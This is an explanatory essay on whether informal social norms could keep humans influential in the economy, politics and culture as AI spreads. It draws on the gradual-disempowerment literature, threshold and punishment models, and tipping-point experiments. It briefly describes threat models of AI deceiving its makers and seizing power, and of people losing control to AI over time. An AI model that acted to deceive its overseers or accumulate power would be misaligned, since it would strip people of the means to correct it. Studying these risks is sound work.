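# Social norms for keeping humans influential in the economy, politics and culture as AI advances

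## The proposal to protect human influence through social norms

Social norms are informal rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to think everyone should. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed such norms as one way to keep people influential in the economy, politics and culture once machines can do most work more cheaply. Under such a norm, a firm, ministry or publisher would leave certain work and decisions to people, even though no law required it, because customers, voters and colleagues would disapprove if it didn't.

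The proposal responds to a worry called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the case for this worry in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer after a longer version appeared in January. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with misuse, such as engineered viruses, or with a machine that deceives its makers and seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that could happen without either, even if each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it and the AI does exactly what its owner asks.

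### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today. People control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people, which is easier to overlook. Firms need workers, treasuries need taxpayers, and songs and ideas need human minds to carry them, so an institution that treats people badly enough loses something it cannot do without. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." On this view, Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

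*What Will Remain for People to Do* supposes that machines come to perform every economically useful task more productively than people. Duvenaud accepts that, in principle, comparative advantage would still leave work for people who are worse than machines at everything, because the machines' time is better spent elsewhere. But he expects this to fail in practice, because past some point hiring, supervising and correcting a person costs more than the person adds. He gives the example that firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour.

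A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to that of rentier states, countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman whose governments live largely on oil income. The paper describes most of their citizens as abjectly poor, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend freely on public services. The Gulf countries may still illustrate the concern better than poor countries would, because their citizens can live comfortably on the state's money and have little say in who governs.

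The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. In the past, a culture that harmed its members tended to die out with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that renounced violence and sex and no longer exists. Once machines produce much of the culture and pass it to one another, an idea can harm people and still spread.

These declines reinforce one another. A firm that profits from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that slowed it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure will be replaced by those who don't, and the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

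This argument rests on incentives, so its strength depends on how much governments treat citizens well because they need them, and how much because of law or conviction. That remains an open question. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the related possibility that present institutions serve people less well than the argument assumes, which would leave fewer working ways to correct problems.

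*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer criticism, agrees that wages will disappear but disputes that all humans will lose power. It argues that some people will still own the capital and that governments can tax whatever AI earns. It also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let control slip away from themselves when they have truthful AI advisers. It guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though engineers have made AI do what people want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. Most people lose their say in either version, so the dispute mainly affects whom a norm would have to restrain, either a small circle of owners and officials or nearly everybody.

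### Norms among the remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest regulation, taxation and cultural norms to prevent AI from gaining excessive influence. Regulation could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. Taxes on AI revenue could fund payments to people and subsidise human participation in key sectors. Cultural norms could favour human agency and discourage AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable. They do not say how such norms would come about.

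Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures have limits. Each gives up value that AI would have produced, and the more it gives up, the more a firm or country gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt a measure, the others gain an advantage. The measures are therefore probably stopgaps, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

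Kulveit has since warned against relying on culture to protect human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal essay of February 2025, describes a pattern in conversations about the argument. When listeners hear that automation will weaken people economically, they answer that the state will redistribute. If told that the state may stop serving people's interests, they answer that cultural values and democratic institutions will prevent that. If told that culture may drift too, they turn to economics or government again. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems lose the same support at the same time. The warning applies to social norms because they are part of culture. For example, a norm that customers enforce by shopping elsewhere works only while ordinary customers have money to spend.

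*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can notice when they have lost a job or a vote, but a loss of influence over culture may never feel like a loss because culture shapes what they want in the first place. The boycott may then never start. If that is right, norms about culture need to take hold early, while enough people still object to losing that influence.

### What makes a rule a social norm

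The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most useful definition for this purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm because they prefer to do so on condition that they hold two beliefs:

- an empirical expectation, the belief that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group follows the rule in situations of that type;
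- a normative expectation, the belief that a sufficiently large part of the group expects them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't.

Other people impose the punishments, or sanctions, through gossip, damage to reputation, and exclusion from later dealings. What counts as "sufficiently large" varies from person to person.

A cook may wash her hands before touching food for several reasons. If she dislikes the feel of grease, she is acting on a private taste. If she does it without thinking, as people brush their teeth, it is a habit. If she wants to avoid a fine from an inspector, she is obeying a law. She is following a social norm if she washes because the other cooks do and would think less of her for skipping it. In a kitchen where nobody washed and nobody minded, taste, habit or the inspector would keep her washing, but she would stop if the norm had been her only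 reason. Real practices mix these motives, and *Norms in the Wild*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bicchieri's book of that name, uses hand-washing as an example of such a mixture. The same distinctions apply to human work. A shopper who just likes bread from a human baker has a taste, which puts no pressure on anybody else.

Bicchieri also explains how a norm can change what people want. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of temptation, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. A player does best by cheating a cooperator, second best if both cooperate, third best if both cheat, and worst by cooperating with a cheat. Each player therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does, and both end up with their third-best result. Where a norm of cooperation exists and the players hold the right expectations, the ranking changes: joint cooperation comes first,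 joint cheating second, cheating a cooperator third, and cooperating with a cheat still last. Each player now does best by matching the other, so joint cooperation and joint cheating are both stable, and the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with the example of a large band of thieves moving into an honest town, where the townspeople lose their own reason to be honest once they stop expecting honesty from others.

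This account describes a norm that already exists, but does not explain how a group arrives at one or how much profit from cheating the changed ranking can withstand. It does imply that private opinion and advertising are not enough to create a norm, and that nobody can amend one the way a parliament amends a statute. Dawes reported in 1972 that every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but that the same landlords guessed only half of other landlords would. Likewise, widespread private dislike of AI judges would not amount to a norm against them until people knew that others shared it. Bicchieri has worked on child marriage with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, telling families that later marriage helps a girl's education commonly fails while they still expect to be penalized socially for waiting.

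### Taking part and having a say

Suppose a planning officer must approve every building permit, but an AI system drafts the decisions and the officer signs each one unread. The same permits would be issued without the officer's judgment. Human participation means that people do the work or hold the role. The officer participates in this sense but has no influence, which requires that people's choices change what the institution does.

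*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers the same possibility for a whole civilisation, in which formal authority could outlast effective influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how this might happen in a market. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI. The people on these teams would still have jobs, but the teams' work could reflect different values from work people would have produced by themselves. Influence is also possible without participation, since a shareholder who never visits a factory can still replace its managers.

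The distinction is a problem for any norm that only keeps people in their posts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have leverage because institutions would suffer without them. An officer whose post survives only because the public disapproves of leaving it empty has no such leverage, since the ministry could cut the post and lose only goodwill.

One candidate norm for each part of life makes the proposal concrete:

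- In the economy, a firm does not dismiss people merely because AI would do their jobs for less, and customers and job-seekers avoid firms that do.
- In politics, no official signs a decision about someone's rights without having reached a judgement that the official can defend in public. Colleagues, the press and voters treat a rubber stamp as a disgrace.
- In culture, publishers, record labels and galleries present as art only work whose main creative choices a person made, and audiences and fellow artists shun anyone who passes off machine work as their own.

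The economic norm mainly protects participation. It gives people influence indirectly, through wages they can spend and work they can threaten to withhold. The political norm aims to protect influence directly, but it is much harder to police because counting signatures does not show whether anyone thought before signing.

### Objections to having such norms

Many people would not want these norms even if they worked. If an AI surgeon loses fewer patients than a human one, a norm that keeps a human in charge would lead to more deaths. Duvenaud expects opinion to shift this way by itself, and told 80,000 Hours that letting a person operate will come to look like handing the scalpel to a child on Take Your Kid to Work Day. So norms can also discourage human participation. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, refusing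 to hand government decisions to an AI that pursues human interests could be a grave mistake.

The reply is that a norm need not cover everything. Surgery is a poor candidate, because the patient has a great deal at stake and operating gives a surgeon little say over society. Legislatures, courts and newsrooms are better candidates. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit asks whose interests a trustworthy AI would pursue if people handed government over to it, given that a powerful company or a state will probably have built it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that forgone wealth is a real loss, but weigh it against permanently losing the means to decide how the wealth is shared. That reasoning supports a few narrow norms far better than a general duty to keep people in work.

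The same critic points out that a gradual process leaves time to study the problem and respond, with capable AI to help, which is a reason to delay adopting norms that have drawbacks. But votes, strikes and boycotts may lose their force as the process advances. This is also why *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass its proposed tax before they lose the incentive. Waiting is safer where the losses are easy to see, as with jobs, than where they may go unnoticed.

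A second worry is that these norms could protect incumbents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists norms that discriminate against women and minorities among harmful norms that persist, and cites experiments by Abbink and co-authors (2017) in which peer punishment sustained inefficient norms. A norm that people must illustrate books could easily become a norm that the current illustrators must do it, at current prices. The remedy is to attach the norm to the role and leave entry open, so that newcomers can take the work and bad practitioners can lose it. Dropping the norm would not end privilege either, since the gains from automation would go first to those who own the machines. Still, the members of a profession are often best placed to enforce its norms, and they have the most to gain from stretching them in their own favor.

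Another objection is that such norms are paternalistic. An adult who enjoys machine-written novels may fairly ask why anyone else should have a say. Duvenaud answers with the example of clickbait, where viewers regret the hours they spend and producers who would rather make something better lose their audience if they try. Free choice in a market can leave both sides with something neither wanted, and a norm might help them escape it while leaving anyone free to break the norm and face disapproval. The reasoning in *Memetic Capture* is a more dangerous reply, because a campaigner who believes culture has already distorted people's wishes can dismiss any wish. A safer reply is that these choices affect others. Each reader who switches to machine-written novels gives up little, but together they shrink the audience that human writers can reach. Readers who care about that might welcome a norm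 that binds them too, but if most readers do not care, the charge of paternalism stands.

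## Theory: when a norm can survive the gains from breaking it

People differ in how many others must follow a rule before they will follow it too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter based a theory of riots, strikes and the spread of new habits on that difference. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

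Suppose each of ten translation agencies is deciding whether to pledge that a person will translate every contract it sells. Each agency has a threshold, the number of other agencies that must pledge before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one agency at each number. The agency with a threshold of 0 pledges first, which brings in the agency with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have pledged. If the agency with a threshold of 3 had a threshold of 4 instead, only three agencies would pledge, because the rest would all be waiting for at least four others. That change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

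In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square joins a riot once enough others have, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 shrinks the riot from 100 people to one. He warns against inferring what people want from what the crowd did. Similarly, an industry in which three of ten firms keep human translators may be almost as willing to keep them as one in which all ten do.

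Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the spread stops where F(r) = r. The variety of thresholds therefore matters as much as their average. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 per cent. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the share acting settles at about 4 per cent of the group. With 13 points, nearly everyone joins, because a wider curve includes more people with thresholds low enough to start the spread.

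Real groups are probably less finely balanced than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to a change in one threshold. An agency that pledges on a whim can raise the count to the number the next agency was waiting for. A campaigner can do the same on purpose by recruiting the one missing agency, which should take far less effort than persuading the whole industry. Experimenters have since measured tipping points, the share of a group that must adopt a new behaviour before most of the rest follow.

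The same arithmetic can undo a pledge, so a norm lasts better when its least willing followers can tolerate a few defections. Suppose all ten agencies have pledged, and each stays only while as many others remain as it needed in order to join. A new owner buys the agency with the threshold of 0 and ends its pledge. The most hesitant agency needs nine others but now has eight, so it leaves. Each departure then leaves the next agency one short, until none remain. If the new owner had instead bought the agency with a threshold of 5, the unravelling would have stopped with five agencies still in. And if no agency had needed more than six others, the pledge would have survived the loss of any three.

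Granovetter does not explain where thresholds come from. When following a norm costs money, thresholds depend largely on what happens to those who break it.

### Who does the punishing

Punishing a rule-breaker usually places a burden on the punisher. A client who drops an agency for replacing its translators has to find another and perhaps pay more, while every other supporter of the norm benefits without sharing that burden. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem on a computer in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

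Each of 20 simulated players gets chances to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. Anyone who sees the cheating may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. Players differ in how boldly they cheat when others might see them and in how often they punish. After every four rounds, the high scorers leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, with small random changes. Only players who punish lose those 2 points, so they tend to leave fewer copies than players who don't, and cheating spreads once few punishers remain.

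Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule of punishing people who see someone cheat and do nothing. Clients would shun an agency that replaced its translators, and also any client who kept using it. Axelrod gave this second kind of punishment the same point values as the first, so the punisher lost 2 points and the person punished lost 9. The norm held in all five runs of the simulation, each lasting 100 generations.

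However, when Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, the norm usually collapsed. When nearly everyone complies, the only cheating left is the kind that hardly anyone sees, so a player who ignores it is unlikely to be punished for doing so. Willingness to punish then drifts down until players can gain by cheating again. Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. In one round a player could gain 3 points by cheating, lose up to 171 for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points at stake in the metanorm to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They think the smaller figures are more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late but seldom at those who don't grumble.

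They also found, oddly, that raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent cheating gave players more occasions to punish those who let it pass. This result depends on a close link between punishing cheats and punishing bystanders, which real people may not have, so it would be rash to welcome bigger temptations. But it suggests that a norm of human work could weaken unnoticed during years when nobody openly breaks it.

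In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson published a more general result in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose people punish those who break a rule, those who fail to punish the rule-breakers, and those who let that failure pass. If being punished is worse than complying, each person does best by complying, whatever the rule requires. Punishment could therefore hold a group to keeping human judges, wearing neckties or automating every job. Managers who lose standing for being slow to adopt AI are already under a norm that favors automation.

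A norm of human participation can therefore be stable even if following it requires sacrifice, though the result gives no reason to expect such a norm to arise. The weakness, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, is that people who follow the norm but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. This problem is smallest where punishers give up almost nothing. For example, a client who already prefers human translators loses nothing by avoiding an agency that has none.

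### What breaking the norm is worth

How large a punishment the norm needs depends on what a firm gains by breaking it. As an illustration, a firm keeps people while

extra cost of people ≤ human premium + (chance of detection × sanction)

The human premium is the extra amount buyers pay for a good or service because a person made or provided it, and the sanction is what the firm loses from others' disapproval.

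Suppose a translator costs an agency $100 per contract and an AI system costs $40. Clients pay $25 more for human translation. If the agency switches to AI and stops advertising human work, there is a 50 per cent chance that clients and freelancers find out, and their disapproval then costs it $80 per contract in lost business. The translator costs $60 more than the AI, but breaking the norm has an expected cost of $25 + 0.5 × $80 = $65, so the agency keeps the translator. If the AI's price drops to $20, the translator costs $80 more and the agency switches, unless the chance of detection rises to about 70 per cent.

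An agency can also switch and keep selling the work as human. It then keeps the premium until someone finds out, so the right-hand side becomes the chance of detection times the sum of the premium and the sanction, or 0.5 × $105 = $52.50. That is less than the $60 it saves, so lying is profitable here even though quietly dropping the human label is not. Buyers' preference for human work therefore fully protects the norm only where buyers can check what they are getting. This is the argument for human provenance, a verifiable record that a person made or did something.

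The sanction also depends on what other agencies do, since few clients will punish one agency for something half the industry does. Suppose the $80 sanction shrinks in proportion as agencies leave the pledge. With the AI at $40, each of the ten agencies stays only if at least eight of the other nine do. If the AI's price falls to $38, each stays only if all nine others do. A small price cut can therefore break a pledge that looked secure, because it raises the threshold for every agency at once.

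AI prices are falling much faster than that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At Epoch AI's rate, the $40 system would cost about $3 after one year and 24 cents after two, so the translator's extra cost would rise from $60 to $97 and then to $99.76. The extra cost can never exceed the translator's full $100 wage, because the AI's price cannot fall below zero.

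A norm worth $100 per contract would therefore survive any further fall in price. Nearly all the damage from cheap AI comes early, so most of it has already happened where a machine does the work for a small fraction of the wage. The actual change would be slower than these figures suggest, because scoring well on a benchmark is not the same as completing a contract, and the agency still has to check the work and answer for mistakes.

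The ceiling can also fall if translators accept lower pay. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Wages there settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. At such wages people cost no more than machines, so there is little to gain from breaking the norm, though the pay may be poor.

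If the AI is better or faster than the translator, the agency can gain more by switching than the wage it saves. Suppose the AI finishes overnight what takes the translator a week, and overnight delivery earns the agency another $300 of profit per contract. Keeping the translator now costs nearly $400, so a norm worth $100 fails. The loss grows with how much the client values speed and accuracy.

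Human review is the clearest example of this problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time, which nobody can mass-produce, so the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check keeps widening. At some point a firm profits by using unchecked systems while others bear much of the risk. An official who must reach a real judgement before signing will hold up more and more decisions as AI drafts them faster. Catalini and colleagues add that firms which automate junior work stop training the people who would later do the checking, so a norm that protects only senior reviewers will eventually run short of them.

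A norm is more likely to survive where extra speed and accuracy soon stop mattering. Few people, for example, want a portrait painted much faster or a sermon made much more accurate.

### Whether competition removes those who keep the norm

An owner with strong convictions can keep employing translators at a loss for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of a conference paper, argues that such owners will not last. Firms that insist on close human oversight will make slower and worse decisions than firms that hand decisions to AI. Investors will prefer businesses that grow by copying software to those that spend years training staff. The law also favours AI, because employers owe payroll taxes and must meet minimum wages and safety rules, while using AI carries few equivalent costs. People will also stop training for work they expect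 machines to take, so a firm that keeps the norm will find fewer good recruits.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to states too. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI more power. Rulers also have their own reason to replace people with AI, since AI systems under their control do not build rival power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Because people can do these things, citizens have good reason to want them in these roles.

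The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military competition constrain how societies develop on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe and also quote MacInnes and co-authors (2024) on states under competition: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

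This argument is strong for firms that sell the same thing to the same indifferent customers, but it weakens when any part of that description fails. Competition drives out rule-followers only if they compete with rule-breakers. A criminal court has no cheaper rival that can take its cases, and a chess league decides who may play. A closed group like these can keep a burdensome rule for a long time if it controls entry and outsiders don't offer a close substitute. The ten agencies lack this protection because an eleventh can open at any time.

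A rule that binds everyone also removes the advantage of breaking the norm. If all agencies must employ translators, they all bear the cost and pass much of it on to clients. The same pressure then arises between countries, because foreign agencies sell machine translation and governments watch one another's growth. The state could instead tax AI revenue and use it to pay each agency the $60 difference. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such measures shift the burden from the economy to the state. As in the rentier states, the government then needs its citizens less, and it also gains power over them. A theatre that depends on a ministry's grant will hesitate to stage a play about the minister, so a subsidy is better at preserving participation than influence.

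Whether a norm survives also depends on which work it covers. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from accessory work, which can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows. Bottlenecks may include energy, food, logistics, science, national security and decision-making. Arts and crafts, hospitality, religious and civic organisations and judicial work may be accessory. If a country wastes 2 per cent of its output each year on human courts and theatres, it stays about 2 per cent behind its rival. But if its norms slow research, the gap widens every year. If it grows by 8 per cent a year while its rival grows by 10, its output is only about 69 per cent of the rival's after 20 years.

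If Restrepo's division is roughly right, rivalry between states seriously threatens a norm for human generals or research directors but poses little threat to one for human judges or novelists. This is a problem because much of people's influence over society comes from their role in security and high-level decisions. Courts are an encouraging exception, since they matter a great deal for influence and perhaps very little for growth.

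### The case from demand

Competition favours human workers when customers want them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects this to happen across a growing part of the economy. He calls it the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and craft. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to widen thin margins, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. One company's change of plan is weak evidence, but it shows how a premium on human work can arise without anyone campaigning for it.

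The theory starts with farming, an example of what economists call structural change, in which money and workers shift between sectors. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do today, though Americans eat at least as much. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, so money and workers moved into factories and then into services.

Part of the explanation is that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things like restaurants, tuition and medical attention. The rest comes from Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), who estimate that rising incomes account for over 75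 per cent of structural change and relative prices for about a quarter.

A household spends $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on human services. If AI makes the goods ten times cheaper and the household buys twice as many, it spends $10 on goods and has $90 left for tutors, cooks and musicians. The high price of human services, usually a complaint about Baumol's disease, then keeps people employed.

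Present spending fits the theory reasonably well. In a 2022 American survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Imas adds that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. Human work can be scarce in a way that machine work cannot, and he reports experiments in which buyers' bids fitted this idea. He expects such demand to keep growing long after people have the goods they need, because there is no natural point at which they stop comparing themselves with others. But if the premium for human work depends on what others admire, much of it may disappear if the people everyone copies take up machine-made art.

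Imas accepts that labour's share of national income may well fall as automation advances. He argues only that spending and jobs will move towards the relational sector, and that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy. The broader set of fields he has in mind already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also thinks the theory fits rich countries better than poor countries that depend on producing commodities for rich ones.

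The economist Philip Trammell, in a comment below Imas's essay, objects to predicting the future from what rich people buy today. Progress makes people richer, but it also brings new things to buy. The rich seem to have outspent the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is close to zero. Recordings, films and games presumably replaced much of that spending, and AI should speed up the invention of such substitutes. Performers are a narrow test, since education and care have grown along with incomes. Still, the objection weakens any forecast that relies on comparing rich and poor households at one moment.

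Restrepo disputes the premium itself, arguing that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch". He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked one. Probably few parents would. The example is persuasive when the buyer wants a result, such as a cure. It is much less persuasive when the buyer wants a human, such as a live singer or a chess opponent, because no amount of computing power turns a machine into a person. Many of the jobs on Imas's list involve both. Parents want their child to learn algebra, and they may also want an adult who knows the child, so the future of teaching depends on how much they would pay for that adult once a machine can teach the algebra.

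Even in Restrepo's model, people keep some accessory work. Their pay stops growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends towards zero. According to Kulveit and colleagues, that share has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. If total pay stood still while output grew by 10 per cent a year, the share would fall to 1 per cent in about 43 years. Workers might live comfortably throughout, but few governments would fear a strike by people who earn 1 per cent of national income.

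All this assumes the household in the example still has its $100. If AI took the job that provided that money, cheap goods won't help the household hire a tutor. Imas has himself described how an economy could shrink this way, because owners of capital already have what they want and displaced workers can't buy anything. He now answers that the owners will keep wanting status and exclusivity for longer than that, and so will keep hiring people.

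That may save the jobs, but a cook or portraitist who depends on a few very rich clients can't easily risk offending them. People would still participate, but influence would pass to the clients. Spreading demand widely requires broad ownership of capital or public payments, and public payments bring back the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

Relational demand is a taste rather than a norm, but it helps a norm by raising the premium, which lowers the sanction the norm requires. It helps little with work that buyers never see. Hardly anyone would pay extra for a human tax auditor or a human vote on a pension fund's board, so norms for these roles must depend on sanctions, the law or a closed group.

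### Whether AI can wear away the values behind a norm

The premium and the sanction both depend on what people care about, and AI may change that. *Memetic Capture* describes three ways it could: AI systems produce a growing share of stories, music and images, choose which of these reach whom, and become the companions, tutors and debating partners with whom people work out what they think. The paper concludes that elections and public consultations, like boycotts, don't protect people enough against a loss they may not notice. In the translation example, the clients' premium would fall from $25 to $5, and the agencies' switch to AI would look like ordinary service to customers.

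In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit warns against counting on one system to rescue another, and that warning applies here too. The essay also describes a "flinch", in which listeners' attention shifts from gradual disempowerment to more familiar AI risks. Kulveit calls the essay a subjective account, and some commenters offered a simpler explanation, that people hear a short summary and find it implausible. Another commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who neither work nor pay taxes. Part of the reply was that workers care about them. Values can evidently sustain a costly practice with little help from incentives, at least while the people who hold them also control the money.

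On this argument, norms would fail completely only if the change in values went unnoticed and norms closely followed private values. Neither seems likely. *Memetic Capture* itself proposes an index of how much culture people make, select and take part in, with an official review whenever part of the index drops sharply. If officials can measure the decline, the public can read about it even if they don't notice it themselves.

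Norms also lag behind private opinion, because people follow them based on what they expect from others. The landlords in Dawes's study misjudged one another's views on unmarried couples, and clients could likewise go on punishing agencies for years after most had privately stopped minding. This lag helps a norm last longer, but the norm collapses if people discover all at once that nobody else minds either.

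Nobody knows how fast the change would come. *Memetic Capture* asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only one work, from 2014, in support. A change in what people want also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They think one can still ask whether a cultural pattern is good for the people who live with it. That is a more useful question than whether the pattern matches what earlier generations wanted.

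The argument therefore supports acting early more than it supports giving up. But an early norm lasts only if someone passes it on. Parents may agree that judges should be human, while their children learn from AI tutors and companions that it hardly matters. Norms about who teaches, who edits and who decides what spreads deserve priority because the other norms depend on them. *Memetic Capture* would go further and impose binding requirements on how companies deploy AI, before values have shifted. Such laws could outlast public support for a time, until voters who no longer see the point of them elect a legislature that repeals them.

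## Experiments on how norms form and break

Granovetter had no measurements of how many people it takes to change a shared rule when he worked out how thresholds start or stop a cascade. Experimenters have since measured this in small groups, mostly of students or online volunteers playing for modest sums. Others have paid people to break a rule they believe in. The experiments on starting a norm are more encouraging, largely because people lose nothing by keeping a new habit once everyone shares it, whereas keeping human workers costs a firm money every day, however many other firms do the same.

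### Overturning a convention

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round a computer paired the members at random. Both members of a pair saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. They each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (Centola and colleagues, *Supplementary Materials*, 2018). Every group soon settled on one name. People working for the researchers then began typing a different name, and kept typing it whatever their partners typed.

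In groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, most ordinary players switched, and in one case the difference between failure and success was a single confederate.

The outcome depended on the confederates' share of the people each player actually met. Ten committed translation agencies would probably change nothing if scattered among a thousand, but they might succeed among forty that deal with one another constantly. A campaign for human work should therefore start in a small, close-knit trade or a single city.

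However, the confederates had no money at stake. In a group of 24 with six confederates, a paid player in a confederate's place would have lost about 6 cents a round at first, while players who kept to the old name gained about 5 cents. A real campaign to change a norm has to find people who will accept such a loss. The game also lacked normative expectations, since nobody thinks a stranger ought to use a particular name for a face.

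The experiment also paid players the same for either name. Centola and colleagues used a computer model to test unequal payoffs. Each simulated player remembers the last 12 names it encountered and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. With equal payoffs, the tipping point is a committed minority of 24.2 per cent. If the new name pays twice as much as the old one, under 10 per cent is enough.

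The opposite case matters more for anyone trying to establish human work where machines are already customary and cheaper. Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the old convention raises the tipping point only slightly. But a calculation from their decision rule, which reproduces both figures above, puts the tipping point at about 42 per cent when the old name pays twice as much as the new one. Supporters of human work would then need a minority more than four times as large as supporters of automation would.

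### How far the 25 per cent figure travels

Newspapers and campaigners treated 25 per cent as a general law of social change, although Centola and colleagues had warned that it was not universal. *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, an essay, argues that the experiment provides very little evidence about issues people care about. That criticism is fair, because participants were agreeing on a name for a stranger's photograph, and few people care about that choice.

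A later review, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), gives the figure some support. It found average tipping points of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical work, within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. But these averages cover only cases in which a minority became a majority, so they don't show how often a minority of a quarter fails. The comparison used only five experimental datasets, and the naming game was among the studies reviewed. The review also places the tipping point where adoption speeds up fastest, which an observer can identify only afterwards.

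The wide range is probably more useful to a campaigner than the average. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Gelfand and co-authors that found that tipping points depend on how a group is connected and how its members think.

Researchers can now estimate each person's threshold. In *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (University of Zurich, 2026), Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani repeatedly asked people to choose between energy policies or between messaging apps, and varied how much support each option appeared to have. Thresholds differed widely. In simulations on real social networks, campaigns that used both thresholds and connections did better than campaigns that used only one. Where hesitant people responded poorly to direct appeals, the best plan was to recruit people with many contacts who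 were already close to switching.

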